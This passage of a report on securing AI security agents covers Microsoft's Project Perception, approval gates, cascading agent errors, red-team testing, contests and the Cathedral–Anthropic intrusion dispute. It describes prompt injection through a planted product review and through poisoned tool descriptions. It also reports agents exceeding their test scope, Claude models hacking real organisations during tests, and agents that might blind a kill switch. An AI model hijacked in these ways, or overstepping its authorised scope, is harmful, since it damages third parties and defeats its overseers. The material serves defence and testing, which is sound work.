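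Wiz says this sequence replaces hours of manual work and that some teams have cut the time to resolve a problem from hours to minutes. In its launch post, Wiz doesn't name the teams or describe how they measured the time.

### The controls on the agents

Each Perception agent works under an assigned identity, much as an employee has an account. The shop can therefore tell from its log whether a green agent or an administrator made a change, and it can withdraw one agent's access without disabling the rest.

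Separate identities also make it possible to give each agent only the access its task requires, a principle called least privilege. The shop's red agent could send requests to the website but not edit the firewall, and the blue agent could read logs but not change them. Forrester advises setting each agent's permissions separately even when they work as a team. Otherwise, an attacker who manipulates the agent that reads email could use the permissions of the one that changes settings.

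Microsoft has published results for its Web App Pen Test Agent on a benchmark by the research lab Incalmo, which added new flaws to 30 open-source web applications. Some of the tasks checked whether the agent stayed within the boundaries of an authorised test. Microsoft's agent passed 91.0% of these, against 50.0% for a basic harness called Terminus. Both used the same model, GPT-5.5, so the improvement came from the software around the model.

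The agent still failed about one boundary test in eleven. At the shop, a failure might mean that the agent attacks the payment company's website because the checkout page links to it. A network rule that lets the agent connect only to the shop's own test site would prevent this no matter how the model behaved.

In the same evaluation, Microsoft's agent solved 31.0% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 15.2% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, although Codex had fewer restrictions. This suggests that restrictions needn't make a red agent less capable. However, Microsoft compared its agent with Codex only on skill and with Terminus only on safety, so the results don't show how Codex would have done on safety or how Terminus would have done on skill.

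Microsoft emphasises human approval more than any other control. Its agents ask before taking "critical" or "high-impact" actions, and United Nations University notes that a user can reject a recommendation, suggest an alternative or stop the session. The customer must decide which actions count as high-impact. Wrongly closing an alert about a real attack could do more damage than a bad firewall rule, but a company might reasonably leave closing alerts off the list because it changes nothing on any computer.

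Stopping a session prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. If an agent has changed six of ten firewall rules when an employee presses stop, the shop has to work out whether six new rules and four old ones are safe together. In November, Montenegro argued in *Agent Security: The Kill Switch Is Not a Containment Strategy* that a kill switch acts late, halts everything an agent is doing, and depends on detection that the agent may be able to blind. Montenegro concluded that containment has to come from limiting an agent's authority from the start. The stop control is still useful for mistakes that a person notices in time.

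Logs let people work out what happened. Microsoft promises a record of every agent action. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) advises customers to check that the record also covers what each agent read, what it decided and who approved the result. The inputs are the most important of these to check, because a hidden instruction in an email could cause a bad decision, and a log of actions would show the decision but not the instruction.

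In October, Microsoft added features for supervising a company's AI agents. They can block an agent's changes, require a person to intervene or shut the agent down (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*). Microsoft argued at the time that a company shouldn't assume an agent is trustworthy just because the company introduced it, as Lagonsin reported. That argument also applies to the agents in Perception, and a buyer should ask whether the Guardian Agents monitor them too.

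### When approval becomes routine

Trent (2026), in the practitioner newsletter *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, calls approval gates "the new runbook". Staff spend less time on the steps of an investigation and more on judging what agents propose, which can be just as repetitive.

Suppose the shop's green agents propose 40 changes a day, and one in 200 would cause damage. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each would need an hour and 20 minutes a day, and would see one bad proposal a week among 199 good ones. After a month, most people would probably approve faster and read less. The agent also writes the explanation that the reviewer reads, so when it is confidently wrong, its explanation is still convincing. Reviewers should see the exact change as well as the agent's summary.

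A company can measure how often reviewers approve harmful proposals by slipping, say, 20 deliberately harmful ones into a month's queue, with the harness set to block them whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers approve five, they are missing about a quarter of such proposals, although 20 is a small sample. United Nations University recommends testing approvals in realistic incidents, when people are tired and an attacker is moving quickly, because a calm demonstration is much easier to pass.

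The vendors respond by asking people for approval less often. Wiz lets customers require approval only when the agent is less sure. Microsoft suggests starting with narrow, low-risk tasks and automating more as confidence grows. Fewer requests should let people review each one more carefully. But nobody reviews the automatic changes beforehand, so those changes need to be easy to reverse. Staff should also base their confidence on checking the results, not merely on the absence of visible problems.

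### Errors that pass from one agent to the next

If the red, blue and green agents each handled 95% of findings correctly and their errors were independent, only about 86% of findings would get through all three stages without a mistake. Forrester warns that agents working together can do worse than this because of cascading failures, in which one agent's error causes more errors.

Missing data can start such a cascade. Trent notes that a detection fails silently if it relies on a data column that the customer's systems never fill in, and that a chain of agents fails in the same way, "only faster and at scale". Suppose the shop's web server records that somebody opened the tracking page, but not which order number they entered. The blue agent searches for strangers who requested many orders, finds none, and reports that nobody has exploited the leak. Given that report, the green agent reasonably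 ranks the repair as routine, and the shop doesn't warn its customers.

Tsegai and colleagues found the same weakness in their triage agents, which tended to treat an empty search as proof of innocence. The harness could reduce the risk by requiring an agent to show that the data it searched could have contained the answer. In the shop's case, the blue agent would first look for the red agent's test requests. If it couldn't find them, it would know the log was no use for finding a thief's requests.

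This conflicts with one of Perception's selling points. Microsoft says that shared intelligence lets a finding move "straight to a fix, with fewer handoffs and less repeated analysis". Some repeated analysis is wasteful, but some helps a second investigator notice the first one's mistake. A reasonable compromise is to let agents share results for minor findings, but require them to go back to the original evidence before closing a serious finding or changing a live system.

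### The platform as a target

A platform like Perception needs access to much of the company, and it produces a list of the company's proven weaknesses with instructions for exploiting them. An intruder who read the shop's list wouldn't need to search for the order-tracking leak. Montenegro describes the risk as a concentration of trust and "blast radius", the amount of damage one compromise can do.

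An intruder might need only an employee's login. Binance's attackers used a stolen computer and an internal AI tool, and a security platform would be more useful to them than most tools. According to Forrester, staff can also run Perception's actions from a command line, which is convenient but gives the company another way in that it must secure. The shop should let few people see the steps that reproduce an unrepaired flaw. It should also let nobody both widen an agent's permissions and approve its actions, so that an intruder would need two logins to do both.

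The agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, and working together gives an attacker more ways to reach them. Suppose a thief writes in a product review on the shop's site that the security team has confirmed order pages are public on purpose. The red agent reads the review while testing the site and mentions it in its finding. The green agent never visits the site, but it receives the claim in a message from another part of the platform and gives the leak a low priority.

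Requiring approval wouldn't stop this attack, because an agent needs a person's approval to change the firewall but not to dismiss a finding, which is what the thief wants it to do. The shop would need someone to review a sample of the findings its agents dismissed. The harness could also mark which parts of a message came from a website so that the next agent can treat them as untrusted, though a model may not always do so.

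Attackers can also get in through poisoned tool descriptions, which TechRepublic reports Microsoft itself has warned about. The risk grows as Perception takes in data from other vendors, because each connection adds text that the customer doesn't control.

Microsoft says Perception inherits the security and governance controls that customers already use, and that people make any critical decisions. Wiz says visible evidence backs every action its agents take. These measures limit what a manipulated agent can do and help staff investigate it afterwards. Neither company's launch material gives a success rate for attacks on the agents themselves, which would be better evidence that they resist manipulation.

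### Outside assessments of Perception

Forrester considers the coordination between agents a major development. It has heard good reports from users of Microsoft's earlier agents, including the one that sorts phishing emails. But it considers Perception much more complex and expects its limits to become clear only in real use. It also notes that Microsoft's first demonstrations covered only web applications.

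Montenegro raised the same limitation with Microsoft. Many intruders get in by persuading a help desk to reset a password, which can't be written down as code the way a flaw in a web page can. Microsoft replied that application security and security operations are merging as flaws become easy to find, and that the same agents can pursue stolen credentials. Montenegro finds this reasonable but wants to see it in practice. The blue agents released since then support Microsoft's reply because they investigate stolen accounts, although they start only after the thief has logged in. Montenegro also thinks Microsoft was right to hold back autonomous repair. Futurum discloses that it works with many technology companies, including some it writes about.

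United Nations University published the most demanding assessment on its C3 site in August, days after the preview opened. The university credits Microsoft with documenting its controls, but considers performance, governance at scale and running costs unproven. It lists seven things for buyers to check. Microsoft has since published material relevant to each, though some of it only describes a feature.

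| What C3 asks | What Microsoft had published by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does it find meaningful risks? | 31.0% of ordinary tasks solved on Incalmo's benchmark |
| Does it improve security work? | The Triage Agent can reach a verdict on about 80% of typical alerts |
| Do approvals work under pressure? | A description of the approval step |
| Is the cost sustainable? | A cost estimator, budgets and a usage dashboard |
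| Can customers restrict permissions? | Least privilege by default, and 91.0% on boundary tests of one agent |
| Can customers audit every action? | A commitment to log every action |
| What happens when something goes wrong? | Shields that customers can remove with one click |

The benchmark results are the strongest entries, but they come from test applications and cover only one agent, which is still in preview. For the first question, C3 recommends comparing Perception's findings with a company's earlier penetration tests and past incidents. The shop could give the red agent an old copy of its website with flaws human testers have already found, and count how many it reports. TechRepublic suggests also tracking how long analysts spend reviewing the agents' work and what share of the recommendations they correct. If that share stays high after several months, the shop has little reason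 to let the agents act without approval.

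## Who runs the tests, how often and with whose permission

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that the testers attacked. Suppose the furniture shop tests its refund agent in September and gives it a tool for issuing gift cards in October. The language model is the same, but a hostile ticket can now do damage that the September test didn't cover. Somebody at the shop has to notice that the new tool requires a new test, find someone to run it, and get permission from every company whose systems the test might reach.

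### When to test

Check Point's *Automated Red Teaming for AI* recommends testing during development, before release, and whenever the model, its instructions or its abilities change. The advice is sound because each stage exposes different mistakes, though Check Point sells these tests and so gains from frequent testing.

| Stage | What a test could catch at the shop | What it would probably miss |
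|---|---|---|
| Development | A refund tool that doesn't check whether the goods came back | Problems that appear only with the real ticketing system |
| Before release | Hidden instructions that get past the finished agent and its guardrails | Anything that changes after launch |
| After a change | A new model that obeys tickets the old one ignored | Changes that nobody reported to the testers |
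| In production | A supplier's unannounced change, or a new type of attack | Harm too serious to risk on live systems |

Repairs take the least work in development, before customers rely on the refund tool. Tests after a change are the easiest to skip, because many changes that affect the agent don't look like changes to it. For example, a courier might edit the description of its tracking connector, or an administrator might widen a database permission. The shop could have its harness keep a copy of every tool description and start a test when one changes. OWASP's list of agent risks can help the shop decide which tests to rerun. A new connector calls for the supply-chain tests (ASI04), a new memory feature for the memory-poisoning tests (ASI06), and a new model for all the tests.

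Testing in production has to be gentler. The shop might invent an order, set the payment service to refuse any refund for it, and then send its live agent one hostile ticket a day about that order.

### Turning a finding into a regression test

A regression test is one that developers rerun after every change to check that an old fault hasn't come back. The shop can make one from the ticket that led to the $640 refund by saving the ticket, the state of the orders beforehand and the rule for deciding whether the attack worked. It must also choose how many times to run the ticket, because an agent may resist an attack by luck.

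Suppose the ticket worked on 10% of runs before a repair. After the repair, the shop runs it ten times and sees no refund. There would be a 35% chance of that result even if the repair had done nothing. The shop needs 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. With 100 saved tickets, that comes to 2,900 runs for each release. Promptfoo's free edition allows 10,000 probes a month, according to Agent Security Index, so the shop could test three releases a month if each run counts as one probe. It would still have to pay for its own agent's use of the model.

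The shop also needs a rule for blocking a release. If a single request for an improper refund is enough to block one, and the repaired agent still makes such a request once in 1,000 runs, the 2,900 runs will block more than nine releases in ten. A more workable rule would allow a small, stated rate of improper requests but no improper payments. The refund tool checks the warehouse's records the same way every time, so even one improper payment would mean the check had broken.

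### Who accepts the remaining risk

At the shop, the security team could run the attacks and maintain the guardrails, while the developer makes the repairs. The manager responsible for refunds should decide whether a 2% attack success rate is tolerable, because the loss wouldn't come out of the security team's or the developer's budget. Before the manager decides, the security team should explain what an attacker could do with 50 tickets.

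The US standards agency NIST takes a similar view in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide. The framework makes a company's executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. It also calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors, or at least staff who weren't the system's front-line developers. A small shop may have only one developer, but a colleague from accounts could still test the agent by spending an afternoon trying to get an improper refund.

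Companies can also accept a risk without noticing. For example, Wiz's Green Agent may recommend ignoring a finding. If an employee agrees and the weakness is real, the company has accepted that risk, even if everyone involved calls it triage. The record of that decision should include the employee's name, the reason and an expiry date. It should also list the changes that would require a new review, such as giving the shop's agent a new way to pay people.

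The people who supervise an agent need testing too. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sorts tests into twelve threat categories in its Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (2025). One category, "checker-out-of-the-loop", covers cases where an agent crosses a limit and the person meant to check it gets no warning or can't step in. A tester could try this at the shop by getting the agent to request a large refund at six on a Friday evening and seeing whether anyone finds out before Monday.

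### In-house teams, consultancies, contests and universities

| Tester | What they usually attack | How often | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The company's own agent, with full logs | At every release | The company |
| Consultancy | Whatever the contract allows | Once or a few times a year | The client |
| Public contest | Simulated agents built for the contest | When sponsors pay for one | Sponsors, and the public if the organisers publish |
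| University lab | Public models, or systems a company opens to it | When a research project needs it | Usually everyone |

In-house testers know about the shop's rule on photographs and can start testing the day something changes. But they tend to share the developers' assumptions, and a manager with a launch date may not welcome what they find.

A consultancy is further from those pressures. TrustedSec, an American security consultancy, announced in October 2026 that it planned to use OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Daybreak Blue models in its work for clients. The AI would assist the tester, and the target is often an ordinary network or application. TrustedSec says it will use the models only with a client's authorisation, decide how to handle data and human review for each engagement, and check the models' findings against the client's real systems before reporting them. These plans are sensible,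 but TrustedSec has not yet evaluated the individual uses.

Contests attract people whom consultancies would be unlikely to hire. The top performer on the original Arena, a contest site that Gray Swan opened in September 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan launched a redesigned Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, up from $171,800 in the 2025 competition. New scenarios were due each week until 2 November.

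Contestants try to hijack AI agents with text hidden in web pages or forum posts. The models on Gray Swan's public site all have guardrails. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes with the guardrails off, and admits only vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements. These private tests may give the companies a clearer view of the model itself, but outsiders can't check the results.

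The contest takes place in simulated environments. Gray Swan and outside testers attack these environments beforehand to see whether an agent could escape, and Gray Swan watches for signs of an escape during the contest. Gray Swan used to ban scripts and bots and require contestants to write every attack by hand. Under the new rules, a human participant must direct each agent being tested. Anyone who ignores an agent that does things it shouldn't is barred from this and later competitions.

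In 2024, people broke some open-source Chinese models within minutes, and skilled contestants could usually break even the best-guarded chatbots within about a day. Contestants now need more technical skill, because attacking an agent involves configuring a test environment and planting text where the agent will find it. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, and Fredrikson says the number would be falling if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep them. The new site therefore trains and recruits testers as well as running tests, with beginners' challenges, certificates and a route into professional testing.

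Some contests are mainly educational. CrowdStrike ran *Agents of Chaos*, a $100,000 challenge, from 31 August to 29 September 2026 to make threats to agents "tangible". The company sells a product that detects such threats, so it also had a commercial interest in the contest.

The shop benefits from a contest if the AI companies use the results to make their models harder to hijack. But nobody in the contest attacks the shop's refund tool or tries to get around its rule on photographs, so the shop still has to arrange those tests itself.

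University labs can spend years on a question that has no immediate customer. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* sets out the terms of the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which the company launched on 27 July 2026 alongside Project Perception. Microsoft's AI red team gave 18 university labs on six continents unrestricted gifts, which don't require the labs to deliver any particular result or product. Some labs study how to attack AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders.

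The second part of EXTRA is a network of specialists who will join Microsoft's tests directly, bringing knowledge of particular languages, regions or types of attack that its own staff lack. They could catch failures that an English-speaking team would overlook. The announcement doesn't say what Microsoft will pay them or whether they may publish their findings, which would let people outside Microsoft learn from their work.

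The gifts may be small. According to Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, the University of Washington received $25,000 for Tseng's lab. If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000. Tseng was previously a postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's safety work. Such links are common in a small field, and unrestricted gifts leave labs free to criticise the donor. But funding a lab is not the same as having it independently examine the donor's products, and EXTRA doesn't commit any lab to testing Perception.

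### When one vendor fills several roles

A company that tests an agent by attacking it may also sell the judge that scores the attack, the guardrail that should have stopped it and the repair. Larger firms have recently bought several specialist testing companies. Agent Security Index recorded most of the owners below as of 9 November 2026. Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera in September 2025.

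| Testing company or tool | Owner | What else the same group sells |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | The models that many target agents run on |
| SPLX | Zscaler, which announced the deal in November 2025 | Guardrails for AI applications |
| Lakera | Check Point | Protection for AI agents while they run |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda, which announced the deal in August 2026 | Enkrypt's own guardrails and policy controls |
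| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike has agreed to buy it, but the deal had not closed | Detection of attacks on AI systems |
| Gray Swan | Independent | Its own guardrail, Cygnal, beside its testing product, Shade |

There are good reasons to buy attack tests and guardrails from the same vendor. That vendor can draft a rule from the log of a successful attack, replay the attack and have the rule working within the hour. A customer with two vendors has to export the log, explain the agent to the second vendor, and wait. It also has to trust another company with a list of its weaknesses.

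However, a company that tests its own guardrail can raise the score without making anyone safer. If the guardrail stops 900 of the 1,000 hostile tickets in the company's own library, its engineers can study the other 100 and raise the score from 90% to 99%, while tickets written by other people get through as often as before. This involves no dishonesty, since studying failures is part of the engineers' job.

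The vendor also benefits from an alarming report when selling a guardrail to a customer who doesn't have one, and from a reassuring report when the contract is up for renewal a year later. A buyer should therefore be most careful with the first test before buying and with every test after the purchase.

OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo raises a different concern, because customers may use the tool to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals. Promptfoo's code is open source, so rivals and customers can inspect the attacks and scoring or maintain their own copy, which protects them better than a promise of neutrality would. Consultancies aren't automatically independent either, so a client whose agent runs on an OpenAI model might ask TrustedSec which models will attack the agent and judge the results.

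Published research on contests has similar ties. Dziemian and colleagues, who described one of Gray Swan's competitions, include employees of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They also include staff from the British and American government AI security institutes, whose involvement makes the results easier to trust because the institutes don't sell models.

The shop can cheaply get much of the benefit of separation by judging the test results itself. Its payment records show whether a refund went out, whichever vendor wrote the ticket. It could use one vendor's combined product for weekly tests and, before each major release, run an attacker from another source, such as the open-source PyRIT. It should keep those attacks from the guardrail vendor until after the test. Buyers can't yet rely on comparison sites for independent testing, since Agent Security Index compares published facts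 and runs no laboratory tests.

### Permission and scope

The shop can authorise attacks only on systems it controls, and it rents its ticketing software, payment service and language model from other companies. If a test of the refund agent reaches the payment company's servers, the shop's permission doesn't cover it, so the testers need either the payment company's consent or a barrier that keeps the test off those servers.

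A written authorisation should list the systems and accounts that testers may attack, the dates of the test and any forbidden methods. It should also define what is enough to prove that an attack worked. For the refund agent, a recorded request to refund an invented order is enough, so testers don't need to read a real customer's address. The authorisation should also set a date for deleting any data the testers collect and give the telephone number of someone who can stop the test at any hour.

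Some faults appear only in the shop's live systems, for instance because the test copy has different permissions. To look for these, the testers can send requests slowly at a quiet time while somebody watches the real orders.

AI agents make scope harder to enforce because they choose many of their own steps. Network rules still limit them more firmly than written instructions do. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during its own tests (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Kok Tin Gan, co-founder of the security firm NyxLab, told Fortune (2026) that the problem is increasingly how to govern which authorities an AI has, "which actions require approval", and how to keep agents within scope.

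The customer may also be liable if a testing agent strays outside the systems it has permission to test. Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the testing company ImmuniWeb, argues in an article published by the company that the excuse "AI did it" has no legal standing. He adds that anyone who uses a testing tool built on another company's model may be liable if something goes wrong. This is one expert's opinion, and the law differs between countries, but a shop hiring an AI tester should still settle in the contract who pays if the agent damages somebody else's systems.

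### Cathedral and Anthropic

On 26 October 2026, a dispute over such a test became public. Cathedral, a security start-up a few months old, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The agents targeted ordinary programs that other companies supply for sales, human resources and IT, and did not hijack Claude. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages.

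Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of these systems. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the exposed data included business contacts at customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or conversations with Claude.

The two companies describe the effort differently. Anthropic says Cathedral spent several days failing to break into its own software before turning to the third-party programs. Both accounts can be true if the 12 hours cover only the part that worked. The shorter figure shows how quickly the agents got through a weak point, but an estimate of the effort an attack takes would need to include the failed days as well.

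They also differ over how well Anthropic's defences worked. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. That is a reasonable performance, but the statement doesn't specify how much of the activity the monitoring missed.

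The more serious disagreement is about rules. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of failing to disclose all of its testing and of overstating the risk to national security. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems that other companies own or operate, even those under an Anthropic web address, and refers researchers to the owners' rules. If that policy governed the test, the third-party programs were out of bounds unless their suppliers had agreed. But Yildirim describes the test as part of a paid bounty programme, and Anthropic has separate rules for its bug bounty. The May 2026 version of those rules doesn't repeat the exclusion, and under it Anthropic may pay $100 for flaws that third parties fix with Anthropic's help. Bounty programmes usually list the systems they cover separately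 from their rules, and Anthropic may have changed the rules by October. It is therefore unclear whether the choice of target broke the rules, and Yildirim specifies only one breach, incomplete disclosure.

Both sets of rules forbid researchers from exploiting a flaw further than they need to prove it, or from opening the content of stored communications. Cathedral's list of Slack messages and transcripts seems to conflict with these rules, although the agents may have opened very few of them. A human tester can stop after reading one message, but an agent works so fast that it may open hundreds before anyone looks, unless its harness stops it after the first.

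To help prevent such disputes, the bounty rules also require researchers to add their user name to every request they send. A company can then tell a test from a real attack in its logs, and compare the logs with the researcher's report to see whether anything is missing.

Neither company is neutral. Cathedral sells security services and has raised $160 million, and Yildirim notes that one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in an earlier falling-out between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in making the intrusion look small. Nobody has named the software's suppliers or the specific flaws, so other companies using the same software can't check whether they are exposed.

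Customers can be left in the same position when a test goes smoothly. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in AI agents but published no advisories. Ordinary software flaws get a public catalogue number and an agreed timetable for disclosure, but The Next Web found no established equivalent for agents. If the furniture shop relied on one of those agents, it would have had no notice that it needed to update or retest it.
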